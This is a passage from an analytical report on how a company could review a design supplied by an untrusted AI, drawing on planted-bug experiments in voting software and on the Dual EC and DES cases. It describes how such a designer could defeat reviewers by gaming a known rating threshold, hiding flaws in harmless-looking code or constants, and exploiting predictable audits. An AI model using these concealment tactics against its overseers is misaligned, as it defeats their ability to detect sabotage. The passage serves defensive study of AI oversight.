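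These are reasonable points, and some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the probability is for. An expert can allow for an opponent's intelligence when judging how likely an attack is against the present defences. But the opponent may choose differently against other defences, so the company or government has to ask the expert again for each one it considers. Brown and Cox's example shows that even the new estimates may be wrong if the expert doesn't know what the opponent can learn. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Parnell chaired the review committee, Brown served on it, and Bennett had managed the assessment for DHS.

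The objection about what terrorists know is much weaker for an untrusted AI designer. A terrorist group has to guess how a pathogen would spread through a city, but an AI that designed an update service may understand that service better than anyone in the company. It is therefore sensible to assume that the AI knows which attack would do the most harm.

### Models that calculate the attacker's choice

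Parnell and colleagues describe three alternatives that the committee proposed. In each, analysts enter the attacker's aims and options, and the model calculates which action best serves those aims. One is a decision tree, which keeps probabilities for uncertain events, such as whether a pathogen can be produced, but treats the attacker's and defender's actions as choices. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) develops this approach for bioterrorism. Another is a game-theoretic model in which the consequences vary at random.

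The third is an optimisation model with three stages. The defender first makes visible investments *d*, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*, and the defender then responds with whatever resources *r* those investments have made available. If *L* is the resulting loss, the defender looks for

min over *d* of [max over *a* of (min over *r* of *L*(*d*, *a*, *r*))].

For each combination of investment and attack, the analysts first find the response that limits the loss most. They then find the worst attack for each investment, and choose the investment whose worst attack does the least damage. This method doesn't require them to estimate how likely the attacker is to choose each option.

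In all three models, the attacker still chooses the best option from a list the analysts provide. Modelling an adaptive opponent corrects the probabilities of known attacks, but analysts still need a catch-all for unknown ones.

### A designer who knows how the rating works

An attacker may also adapt to the risk assessment itself. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail, so he chooses the middle one. The attacks ranked as most likely will therefore never happen, whatever order the experts produce.

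A designer has more freedom than this attacker, because it can change the design as well as choose the attack. If it knows that the company approves any design rated below 0.1, it can keep closing the likely routes until the rating is low enough. If the company also published a formula for the catch-all, the designer could take that into account.

The company can make its review harder to predict. Suppose its analysts have time to examine only one of the update service's five components in depth, and always find a planted flaw in the component they examine. If they always choose the signing service, the designer will plant the flaw elsewhere and they will miss it. If they choose at random after receiving the design, they will find the flaw 20% of the time, wherever it is. A 20% chance of detection may deter a designer that has much to lose, but it's a weak safeguard on its own. It is weaker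 still against an attack path made of several harmless-looking steps, because analysts may examine a component on the path without recognising its role in the attack.

Brown and Cox favour putting less effort into predicting where attacks will come and more into resilience, the ability of a system to withstand or recover from disruption. For the update service, the company might send each release to 1% of its machines and wait a week. With 100,000 machines, a malicious package that does visible damage at once would then affect 1,000 of them, whichever path the attacker used to insert it. A patient attacker could get around this limit by keeping the package inactive until every machine had installed it. The company would also need a way to restore its machines without using the update service. Someone other than the AI would have to design it, because a system that can replace software on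 every machine is an attractive place for the AI to hide a second attack path.

The optimisation model can also help a company judge its own review procedure. The company chooses a procedure, the designer responds with the most harmful design that would pass, and the company limits the damage if an attack occurs. Analysts cannot calculate the designer's response exactly, because it could be a design nobody has imagined, but they can test whether a harmful design could pass. The company could ask some of its engineers to produce a design with a planted attack path and have colleagues review it without knowing where the path is. If the design passes, the procedure is inadequate against any designer at least as capable as those engineers. Even if the reviewers find the path, a more capable designer might still succeed.

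## Voting software: experts searching for planted bugs

Two groups of researchers have tested whether reviewers can find attacks deliberately planted in voting machine software. A company could run the same kind of experiment by asking some of its engineers to plant an attack path and their colleagues to find it. Voting software suits this experiment because the people who write it may care who wins, and ballot secrecy prevents anyone from checking with voters afterwards that the machine recorded their choices correctly. The reviewers in both experiments read a finished program, so they could see details that a design leaves open.

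### The Pvote review

Ka-Ping Yee wrote Pvote, a program for voting machines, as part of his doctoral work at Berkeley. He kept it to 460 lines of Python so that it would be easy to verify. It is this short partly because election staff prepare the images and sounds for every screen in advance, so the machine only has to present them and keep track of the voter's choices.

Experienced reviewers examined the program, spending part of the review on a version with a deliberate flaw. *RSA is dead* (Wagner, 2013), a message to a cryptography mailing list by one of Yee's thesis advisers, describes the setup. The reviewers knew that a 100-line region of one file contained at least one bug. They also had the rest of the program, in case they needed to understand how the parts worked together. Yee and Wagner explained Pvote's design principles to them and gave them an assurance document, a detailed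 argument that the program was secure, fit for its purpose and free of bugs. Yee and Wagner had written this document for the original program, so part of the argument must have been false for the altered one.

Yee and Wagner chose a bug that logic and accuracy testing, a common check before elections, would miss. In this test, officials cast test ballots, typically with at least one vote for each candidate, and see whether the machine counts them correctly. If no tester went back and changed a choice, for example, a machine could pass and still record the wrong candidate whenever a voter did so.

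Yee warned the reviewers to treat him and Wagner as adversaries who might lie. Checking every answer would have used up the limited time, so the two sides agreed that Yee and Wagner would answer a factual question truthfully if the reviewers could conceivably have checked the answer mechanically or with an independent source. This covered questions about Python, the text of the code and the program's behaviour when it ran.

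A company could make the same distinction with an untrusted AI. Its analysts could ask the AI which routines in the update service delete a client's stored version number, because they can search the code or the design for any it leaves out. They should not rely on the AI's account of why the repair routine deletes it. A promise would not constrain a hostile AI, though, so the analysts would still have to check some of its answers, preferably without the AI being able to predict which ones.

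Yee's dissertation describes three inserted bugs, although Wagner's message mentions only one. The dissertation is the better source, since Yee wrote it soon after the review and Wagner was reconstructing one version of the code years later. In *how reliably do audits spot backdoors?*, Frantz (2013), another contributor to the discussion, also refers to several bugs. Frantz knew some of the reviewers, considered them very good at finding obscure bugs, and called the small number they found "quite scary".

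The review shows that skilled people can miss a planted bug even when they know it exists and have only 100 lines to search, though three bugs are far too few to show how often this happens. Yee concluded that small teams and short timeframes are inadequate for adversarial review, in which the author of the code may be trying to deceive the reviewers. The phrase "at least one" made the task realistic in one respect, because a reviewer who found a bug could not tell whether there was another.

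Cox (2013), in *how reliably do audits spot backdoors?*, objected that bugs in just 100 lines would have been found within a year of open-source review. Frantz replied that Yee had kept the region to 100 lines only because the reviewers had little time. He added that a real system would probably be many times larger, especially counting the compiler and the other software it needs to run.

Cox may well be right about 100 lines that many people actually read. But he also complained about gksu, a small Linux program that asks the user for a password. Its source code was public, and Cox, who thought highly of his own ability to read code, still could not understand it. Publishing code does not help much if capable readers give up on it.

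### Hack-a-Vote

The second experiment, at Rice University, used a demonstration voting program called Hack-a-Vote, which is about 2,000 lines of Java. A voter enters a PIN, picks a candidate in each race and confirms a summary of the choices. A central console checks the PIN, cancels it after use and generates a new one at random. When the election closes, the program shuffles the ballots so that nobody can match them to voters by their order, then counts them and writes them to disk.

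The developers first built a version that changed votes for other candidates into votes for a favoured one, with a probability that the cheater could set in advance. The cheating code took about 150 lines in one file. If the probability is 1% and testers cast 50 votes for the other candidates, the chance that the machine changes none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In an election where those candidates receive 10,000 votes, the machine would change about 100.

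The developers then took out the cheating code and gave the program to a graduate class in computer security. Working in pairs, the students spent two weeks playing programmers paid to rig an election without getting caught. Each pair then had one week to audit the programs that two other pairs had altered. The students had seen the original program, but the rules forbade them to compare the two versions directly, since a standard tool would have shown every changed line. Real auditors have no clean copy to compare with, and neither do analysts reviewing an AI's new design.

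Many of the planted changes depended on a guess about how other people would test or read the program.

| Planted change | Why it could go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Add votes for one party, but only on terminals numbered above 2 | Testers would probably use no more than two terminals |
| Start favouring a candidate after a set number of votes | Testers would cast only a limited number of votes |
| Accept any PIN of more than nine digits | The console did return an error, but the terminal read only the number at the start of the message |
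| Submit the ballot when the voter presses "Start over" | The voter does get to start over, as the button promises |
| Renumber the ballots instead of shuffling them | The numbers no longer show the order in which people voted, but the ballots are still in that order |

A designer could use the trick in the second row against the update service. If the design has each client store the version number in a single byte, which can hold only the values 0 to 255, a client that installs release 256 will store 0. The client would then accept version 8 again. Tests with a few dozen releases would never reveal the problem, and anyone who found it would probably take it for a common programming mistake.

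Another pair of students weakened the PINs. Programs usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and this pair used the number of seconds since the last full hour, which gives only 3,600 possible seeds. Suppose PINs have four digits and a voter learns two that the console produced one after the other. On average, about 3,599/10,000 = 0.36 wrong seeds would produce the first PIN, but only about 0.00004 would produce both. The voter could therefore try every seed, find the right one and predict later PINs, even though the PINs would still look random to a tester.

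The subtlest change affected the vote count. Hack-a-Vote keeps the totals for each race in a hash table, which uses a short routine to decide whether two entries are the same candidate. One pair rewrote this routine, and a related one, so that two candidates counted as the same if one's name was the beginning of the other's. If Ann Lee received 300 votes and Ann Leeson 400, the table would show one of them with 700 votes and omit the other. Most tests would miss this because few sets of test candidates include two such names.

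### What the student auditors missed

Two pairs audited each program. With one exception, at least one of the two found every hack, and for about two thirds of the hacks both did. These figures allow a rough estimate of how good a single pair was. If every hack was equally easy to find and the two pairs worked independently, the chance *p* that a pair found a given hack satisfies

*p*² = 2/3,

so *p* is about 0.82. The chance that both pairs missed it is then (1 − 0.82)², or about 3%. In a class that planted 20 hacks, auditors would completely miss 0.7 of them on average, so one complete miss is roughly what the calculation predicts.

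The result is far better than the recall of 0.36 among the students who used STRIDE, but the auditors at Rice only had to look for a few changes to a short program they already knew.

An 82% detection rate would also be a poor estimate of how often reviewers would catch a designer who can choose among hacks, because each pair of students submitted its hack without knowing how hard it would be to find.

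The hack that both pairs missed was a command-line option, an extra instruction that someone can add when starting a program. It disrupted the voting terminal's communication with the console, so nobody could vote on that terminal. Someone could have used it to keep people in one neighbourhood from voting. Auditors found some other changes but did not work out what they would do. One of these merged candidates with similar names, although a mistake in the hack may have made it harder to analyse.

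Neither of these two changes looks out of place in the code, since many programs have command-line options and Java programmers often write their own rules for when two entries are the same. The harm occurs elsewhere, when someone starts the terminal with the option or when the hash table applies the new rule, so an auditor has to trace each change's effects through the system to find it. The repair routine in the update service also seems harmless until one asks what else depends on the old settings it deletes. Two cases are not much evidence, but they suggest that analysts should ask what each part makes possible elsewhere as well as whether it looks suspicious.

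Noticing a change without understanding it may be little better than missing it. Suppose an auditor reports that the rule for comparing candidates is unusual. The author can reasonably reply that it allows for shortened names, and the auditor may accept this unless she has worked out that the rule could make a candidate disappear from the result.

*Hack-a-vote* (2008), a news release from Rice University, describes a later class that did the exercise. Dan Wallach, who taught it, said students "often, but not always" found the hacks. He doubted that certification and testing of real voting machines would catch such changes, since real voting software is much larger and more complex.

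### How far the results apply to an AI's design

The reviewers in both experiments knew there was something to find, so a pair of students who had found nothing after four days knew to keep looking. But analysts who find nothing in an AI's design may take this as a reason to stop.

How much reassurance a clean review should give depends on how well the analysts would do against this particular designer. Suppose they initially see a 10% chance that the design contains a planted path. If their review would find such a path 82% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to

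(0.1 × 0.18) / (0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02.

If the designer can hide a path so well that the review would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9), or about 0.08. The analysts would write the same report in both cases.

The reviewers also had much less to search than most analysts do. The region in Pvote was about a fifth of a very short program. The code of a real Diebold voting machine had over 50,000 lines, 25 times as many as Hack-a-Vote. An employee of a company that independently reviewed the Diebold code thought malicious code would be easy to hide there, with a 99.9% chance of going unnoticed. That figure is one person's guess, but the Rice result gives no reason to expect reviewers to do well at finding planted bugs in a program of that size.

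Both experiments also restricted the people planting the flaws. Yee and Wagner added their bug as an afterthought to a program that Yee had designed to be secure, and Wagner contrasts this with a program written from the start to conceal a back door. The students at Rice could not make drastic changes, such as rewriting a whole subsystem. An AI that proposes a new design has neither restriction, so it can choose an overall structure in which a planted path looks natural.

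The people who planted the flaws were also about as skilled as those who looked for them. Students audited other students' work, and the Pvote reviewers were experts, like Yee and Wagner. Cox thought the result would have been different if he had inserted the bugs and Wagner had looked for them. If he is right, even a difference in skill between two experienced programmers can decide whether a review succeeds. Detection probably falls as the designer becomes more capable than the reviewers, but neither experiment varied the skill gap on purpose, so neither shows how quickly.

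The main advantage a company's analysts might have over these reviewers is time. The students had other work and only one week for two programs, and Frantz blamed a shortage of time for the small region in the Pvote review. A company could assign more people for longer and add AI systems that search for planted flaws. More time probably helps most with flaws that reviewers would recognise once they reached the right lines. It may do little for a flaw like the command-line option, which reviewers can read without seeing why it matters.

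### Making a design easier to review

To help reviewers, Yee recommended restricted programming languages, a smaller amount of critical code, derivation maps and long public review. Most of these changes give a hostile author fewer places to hide a bug.

A restricted language leaves out features that make code hard to follow. The Rice students used several such features of Java. One pair gave a variable the same name as a class, so a line that appeared to run one piece of code ran another. Others triggered errors on purpose to make the program skip a security check. Reviewers would not have to look for these tricks if the language made them impossible. But a restricted language would not have stopped the command-line option, which used no unusual features. Yee's own reviewers also missed bugs in a program he had written for clarity.

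A company can impose a similar restriction on designs by listing the components and types of connection it will accept. It can also follow Frantz's rule that "obscure code has no place in any security system" and reject whatever its analysts do not understand, without requiring them to prove that it is dangerous. The company would lose some good designs, especially from an AI that is a better engineer than its staff, because some of the AI's best ideas might be the hardest for them to follow.

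Reducing the critical code, the part that must be correct for the system to be secure, can make planted bugs disproportionately easier to find. Frantz points out that a back door can depend on innocent-looking insertions in several places, so the search gets harder faster than the code grows. If a back door needs two lines that are harmless separately, a reviewer of *n* lines has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs to consider.

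| Code to search | Lines | Pairs of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Marked region of Pvote | 100 | 4,950 |
| All of Pvote | 460 | 105,570 |
| Hack-a-Vote | 2,000 | 1,999,000 |
| Diebold voting machine | 50,000 | about 1.25 billion |

The Diebold code has 500 times as many lines as the marked region but about 250,000 times as many pairs of lines. No reviewer compares every pair, and in a well-organised program most lines cannot affect each other. So dividing a program into parts that communicate in only a few ways also shortens the search, provided the reviewers can confirm the divisions themselves.

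Moving work out of the critical part helps only if somebody can still check that work. Pvote's screens, for example, come from files that election staff prepare before the election. An attacker could swap two candidates' names in those files, so officials have to inspect the files as well as the program. Inspecting the files is probably easier than inspecting code that draws each screen during the election, because officials can look at the finished images.

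A derivation map is a diagram that traces a running program back to its source code and to the tools that turned that code into the program. A data-flow diagram of the update service shows the build server sending a package to the signing service. A derivation map would also show the compiler and the build scripts, and where each of them came from. If the AI wrote the scripts or chose an unusual compiler, the map would show that the package depends on the AI in ways that its source code does not reveal. Analysts would still have to examine those tools. The AI should not draw the map, because whoever draws it can leave tools out.

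Automatic checking can do some of the work if people first decide what to check. In the last part of the Rice course, the students repaired a flawed procedure that a Diebold machine used to recognise smart cards. They began by considering the threats to a voting system, then designed a better procedure and used a program to verify it. They also had to explain which threats the new procedure would stop. A company could follow the same order with an AI's design, writing the specification only after its own analysts have listed the threats, so that the check covers more of what matters.

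Long public review addresses the shortage of people and time, and it is closest to what Cox had in mind. But it does not ensure that anyone reads the right lines carefully. Researchers were still finding serious security holes in Sendmail, a widely used email program, after it had been open to inspection for nearly 20 years. Public review also works better for a voting program, which changes rarely and which many people have a reason to inspect, than for a design that one company needs next month. Such a company could publish only the small critical part, such as the code that decides whether a client accepts a package, and pay outsiders for each flaw they find. It would have to keep that part unchanged long enough for the review to still apply to the code its machines were running.

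## Cryptographic standards: Dual EC, DES and the choice of constants

Cryptographic standards receive the kind of long public review that Yee recommended for voting software. They are short, and specialists all over the world have professional reasons to look for flaws in them. But readers often can't tell why the author of a standard chose particular numbers, such as the entries of a table or the coordinates of a point on a curve. In two cases, the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew more about such numbers than outside reviewers did. Dual EC very probably contains a back door, while the numbers that outsiders suspected in DES made it stronger.

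### A random number generator with a hidden key

Computers make secret keys from random numbers. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a small amount of true randomness into as many numbers as a program needs. It keeps a secret internal state, and at each step it calculates an output and a new state from the old one. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later outputs. Some outputs are public, because protocols such as TLS, which protects web traffic, send random numbers unencrypted at the start of a connection. Other outputs become secret keys, so the public ones must not reveal the state.

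Dual EC DRBG (Dual EC for short) does its calculations with two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a rule for adding points on such a curve, and *sP* means *P* added to itself *s* times. Calculating *sP* from *s* is easy, but recovering *s* from *P* and *sP* is infeasible on a large, well-chosen curve. If the state is *s*, and *x* means the first coordinate of a point, then

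output = *x*(*sQ*)

next state = *x*(*sP*).

For any such pair of points on the standard curves, there is some number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. An attacker who knows *d* and sees an output can work out the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

The first coordinate of the result is the generator's next state. The most common version of Dual EC drops the first 16 bits of each 32-byte output, but the attacker can try all 65,536 possible values.

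Ordinary powers illustrate the trick if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. If *Q* = 5 and *d* = 3, then *P* is 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. From state 7, the generator outputs 5⁷, which leaves 17, and moves to state 10⁷, which leaves 14. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows *d* can calculate 17³, which also leaves 14, and so learn the new state without knowing the old one.

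Nobody can feasibly calculate *d* from the standard's *P* and *Q* alone, but whoever chose *Q* could have generated it by multiplying *P* by a secret number, which would make *d* easy to work out. An analyst might mark the step "find *d*" in an attack tree as impossible, which would be correct for everyone except the person who chose the points.

### Reviewers who found the weakness

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the standard's history from public records and from documents that others obtained under freedom of information law. The date for BSAFE, a widely used cryptographic library made by RSA Security, comes from Niederhagen's slides, also titled *Dual EC*.

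| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | The US proposes a draft to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that includes Dual EC and its points |
| 2004 | RSA Security makes Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE |
| January 2005 | Two researchers at Certicom, a Canadian company, describe the back door in a patent application |
| 2005 | ISO publishes a standard that includes Dual EC |
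| June 2006 | NIST publishes its own standard with Dual EC |
| August 2007 | Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft present the attack at a cryptography conference |
| September 2013 | Newspapers report on leaked NSA documents about weakening encryption |
| December 2013 | Reuters reports that the NSA paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default |
| 2015 | NIST leaves Dual EC out of its revised standard |

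The people behind the NIST standard knew less about this kind of mathematics than the designers did. John Kelsey, one of its two listed co-authors, wrote "here's the limit of my competence" in an internal draft about generators of this type, and asked for help from colleagues or "one of the NSA guys". In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key would be enough to open the back door. Johnson added that there was another way to generate *Q*, but the NSA had rejected it and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey wrote that he hadn't seen why this mattered.

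Other reviewers, including the Certicom researchers and Ferguson, had noticed the attack by 2005. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported it to the American committee working on a parallel standard. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted existing devices with those points to be able to get government certification, and said it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST then added an appendix that explained how to do this but advised against it, and kept a rule that denied certification to any product with different points.

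Analysts had found the attack path before NIST published the standard, but it stayed in because the people with the power to remove it accepted the designer's assurance. They could have removed it without deciding whether the NSA was honest. NIST could have calculated a new *Q* by applying a hash function, which nobody can feasibly reverse, to a published text. Honest users would have lost nothing, and the NSA would have had no practical way of knowing the new *d*.

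Public warnings had a limited effect too. In their 2007 slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*, Shumow and Ferguson reported that after replacing *Q* with a point of their own, they could identify the generator's state from 32 bytes of output in every trial. They suggested discarding more of each output and generating a new *Q* for each copy of the generator. That November, Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* told readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the standard.

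Most academic cryptographers then assumed that Dual EC was dead. In 2013 they learned from NIST's list of validated products that dozens of commercial libraries still included it. It was slow and its outputs were slightly biased, so companies had little technical reason to choose it. A review can therefore reach the right conclusion and still fail to protect users who never hear of it, or whose suppliers have been paid to ignore it.

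### What is proven about intent

The mathematics proves that whoever chose *Q* could have kept a key to the generator. Kelsey has publicly confirmed that the NSA supplied the design. The *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. It also reported that the agency privately called its effort to promote the standard "a challenge in finesse".

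But nobody outside the agency has shown that it kept *d*. Shumow and Ferguson said in 2007 that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a back door. Studying the points can't settle the matter, because *d* exists whether or not they were chosen honestly. Someone could prove the agency's guilt by publishing *d*, but the agency could hardly prove that nobody there ever wrote the number down.

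Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so slow and ugly. This innocent explanation doesn't account for why the agency stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to generate *Q*, or why it reportedly paid RSA Security to make the generator the default. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on either point. The evidence for a deliberate back door is strong, but nearly all of it comes from documents and the behaviour of people around the standard. Analysts who had only the design would have known little more than that a back door was possible.

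### Implementation details that opened or closed the back door

Even someone who knew *d* could use it only if programs exposed enough of the generator's output. The 2006 standard let a program mix additional input, such as the time, into the state before each request for random numbers. This often blocked the back door, because the attacker could no longer get from a short output to the next state. In March 2007 NIST added one more calculation at the end of each request, which made the back door work again if the attacker could guess the additional input.

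The official reason for the change was to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the current state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have protected those outputs more fully without repairing the back door. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* (2014) offers the theory, clearly labeled as such, that NIST had allowed additional input without knowing that it would interfere with a back door, and that the NSA later persuaded NIST to change the standard.

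Bernstein and colleagues summarise experiments in which they and other researchers replaced the Dual EC points in four TLS libraries, then tried to break connections on a cluster of 16 processors.

| Library | Detail that affected the attack | Longest time needed |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | Reveals 30 consecutive bytes of one output | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | Reveals only 28 bytes, so 32 bits are left to guess | 64 minutes |
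| Microsoft SChannel, one connection | Alters part of the public number before sending it | About 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | Mixes in the time, a counter and a process number | 83 minutes if only the exact microsecond is unknown |

OpenSSL needed the repair because its certified version failed its own self-test whenever someone selected Dual EC, so probably nobody had ever used the generator in that version. The certification process had missed this fault, even though it stopped the program from working at all.

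Extended Random, a proposed extension to TLS, would have lengthened the random numbers that computers exchange in public, cutting the typical work of the attack on Dual EC by a factor of about 65,000. One of its two authors worked for the NSA. The stated reason was that the public numbers should be at least twice as long as the security level for "cryptographic parity", a phrase the proposal didn't define. A reviewer who considered the extension without Dual EC in mind would have had no reason to object.

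In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, which many organisations used to encrypt traffic between offices. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) analysed the software in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. One piece of code was a conventional back door in the password check. The other change only replaced Dual EC's *Q*, which allowed anyone who knew the matching *d* to decrypt recorded traffic without touching the devices again. According to the blog post *On Juniper backdoor* (2015), an unknown attacker altered the code in 2012, when the devices had already contained Dual EC for years.

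As precautions, Juniper used its own *Q* instead of the standard one and meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the state. But two routines shared a loop counter. The first routine left the counter at its final value, so the loop that should have run the second generator never ran, and the devices sent out raw Dual EC output.

The 2008 release that introduced Dual EC also made two other changes. The devices began to send 32 random bytes at the start of a connection instead of 20. With only 20, an attacker would have had to guess the other 12 from 2⁹⁶ possibilities, which is infeasible. The devices also began generating these public bytes in advance, so the attacker could usually recover the generator's state just before the device produced the secret key for the same connection.

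A programmer could defend each change. Longer random numbers sound safer, generating them in advance saves time, and careless use of a shared counter is a common mistake. Checkoway and colleagues showed that together the changes made the devices vulnerable from 2008, but one cannot tell from the code whether anyone intended this. The programmers' intentions hardly mattered to an attacker in 2012. The design already allowed whoever chose *Q* to read the traffic, so the attacker only had to replace a few constants.

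An update service designed by an AI could be taken over in the same way. If one stored value determines whose packages clients accept, an outsider who can change that value doesn't need to add suspicious code. Analysts can look for such values without guessing at anyone's motives by asking, for each constant, what someone who chose it could do.

### The unexplained tables in DES

Outsiders also suspected a trapdoor in the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM designed it around 1974 with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds. Each round uses eight tables called S-boxes, each of which takes six bits and returns four. Without the S-boxes, DES would be a set of linear equations that anyone could solve.

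The government published every entry in the DES substitution tables but not the reasons for them. In 1976 researchers at Stanford worked out several of the design rules from the tables alone. No attack published at the time explained what the rules were for.

The explanation came around 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. An attacker using this method has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES combines message bits with key bits by the XOR operation (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. For two messages *a* and *b* and a secret key *k*,

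(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing either input. Some output differences are more common than others. For example, when the input difference is 110100, one S-box gives the output difference 0010 for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. An attacker who can predict the differences through enough rounds can work out parts of the key.

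Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally explained the tables. He had helped design them, and he wrote that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One rule was that no output difference could occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs. Another limited the attacker's most promising pattern, which covers two rounds, to a probability of 35/8,192. An attack on the full cipher needs this pattern six times in a row:

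(35/8,192)⁶ ≈ 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

Because of IBM's design rules for DES, Biham and Shamir's attack needs the target machine to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, which makes it impractical. Coppersmith says that IBM kept the rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers.

Coppersmith was defending his own work, but other cryptographers can check the tables against his rules. His account shows that the designers took one secret attack seriously, but it doesn't prove that DES has no other kind of trapdoor. A designer could protect a cipher against everyone else's attacks while keeping one for itself. Mitsuru Matsui soon found another method, linear cryptanalysis, that needs less text. One of IBM's rules gave partial protection against it, but Coppersmith could not recall the team using the stronger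 rule that would have helped more. This looks more like a gap in the designers' knowledge than a plan. Coppersmith noted that Matsui's attack was still much harder than trying every key, and anybody could see from the published standard that the key had only 56 bits.

The reviewers of the 1970s were right that somebody had chosen the tables for a secret reason, but they couldn't tell whether the reason was hostile or protective. If both kinds of designer are equally likely to leave an odd choice unexplained, finding one should not change the reviewers' opinion of the designer. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the designer is hostile, and that either kind would leave such a choice half the time. After finding one, the chance is still

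(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1.

Suspicious reviewers would have been wrong to replace every constant they didn't understand. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the DES S-boxes resisted differential cryptanalysis much better than random tables would have, so filling them with random entries would have removed a protection the reviewers didn't know about. With Dual EC, by contrast, a new random *Q* would have been just as good for every honest user.

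Analysts can use this difference when they review an AI's design by asking the AI whether a random value would work as well as the one it chose. If it says yes, the company can pick a random value itself. If it says no, the AI has to give a reason, which the analysts can test. They may be unable to check the reason if it involves an attack they can't understand, or if the AI refuses to describe the attack because the description would be dangerous, as IBM would have had to do if asked about DES.

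### Searching for an innocent explanation

Cryptographers often try to avoid suspicion by taking constants from a source they obviously didn't control, such as the digits of π. The hash function MD5, for example, uses values of the sine function, and SHA-1 uses square roots. Such constants are called "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, after magicians who show the audience their empty sleeves.

The designer can't change the digits of π, but can decide to use π instead of *e*, and can also decide how to turn the digits into a constant. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, measured how much freedom this leaves. They studied elliptic curves of the form

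*y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*,

where a standards body chooses the coefficients *a* and *b* for everyone. They imagined a dishonest standards body that knows of a weakness affecting a small share of the curves that pass all public security tests. As a harmless stand-in for this weakness, they mostly used curves with the characters BADA55 in a coefficient, written in hexadecimal, a notation with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F.

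They considered five standards of proof that the public might demand.

| What the public demands | What the dishonest designer varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The curve passes the public tests | The coefficient | A suitable curve after 1,131 steps, in 78 minutes on one processor core |
| The coefficient is the hash of a published seed | The seed | A property with a chance of 1 in 2³² (about 4.3 billion), in 7 hours on 41 graphics processors |
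| The seed comes from a famous constant | The procedure for deriving the coefficients | About 2²⁰ (a million) procedures tried |
| The curve has the smallest suitable coefficient | The definition of "smallest" and "suitable" | 294,912 arguable choices |
| The curve is the fastest secure one | The security requirements | Fewer than 960 curves |

A designer that has to derive a curve from a hashed seed can still choose a weak one. Nobody can work backwards from a desired curve to the seed that produces it, but the designer can hash one seed after another until a weak curve comes up, and then claim that the seed was the first one it tried. The widely used NIST curves come with unexplained seeds. The cryptographer Michael Scott asked "Do they want to be distrusted?" when he complained about this in 1999.

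The Brainpool consortium therefore took its seeds from the digits of *e*. Bernstein and colleagues listed the decisions involved in such a procedure, showing that it also leaves a good deal of freedom.

| Decision | Options tried |
|---|---|
| Which constant to use, or its reciprocal | About 34 |
| Where in the constant's digits to begin | About 2 |
| Whether to cut off or round the remaining digits | About 1.5 on average |
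| Which hash function to use | 10 |
| How to combine a counter with the constant | 9 |
| How long to make the input to the hash function | 6 |
| In which order to store the bytes | 2 |
| How to derive *a* and *b* | 8 |

Multiplying these gives roughly 880,000 procedures, close to the million or so in their estimate. BADA55 appears in a given coefficient with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁷, so about 2²⁰/2¹⁷ = 8 of the procedures should produce it. One procedure that did takes its seed from the cosine of 1 and uses a modern hash function. It is simpler than Brainpool's procedure, and each step has a respectable justification. Bernstein and colleagues published a second example containing BADA55 so that readers could be reasonably sure they had chosen the string before searching.

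They report that people who see only one procedure find it extremely hard to imagine a million others. Similarly, people in the car experiment gave too little weight to causes they couldn't see. Reviewers can confirm that an AI's stated derivation of a number works, but they also need to estimate how many equally good derivations the AI could have offered.

The study doesn't show that any real curve is weak. Nobody has published a weakness that affects a suitable share of the accepted curves, and Bernstein and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether such an attack has ever happened. Their count of 294,912 choices also depends partly on judgment, because they included options they thought the public would accept, and a sceptical expert might reject some of them.

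### Rigidity

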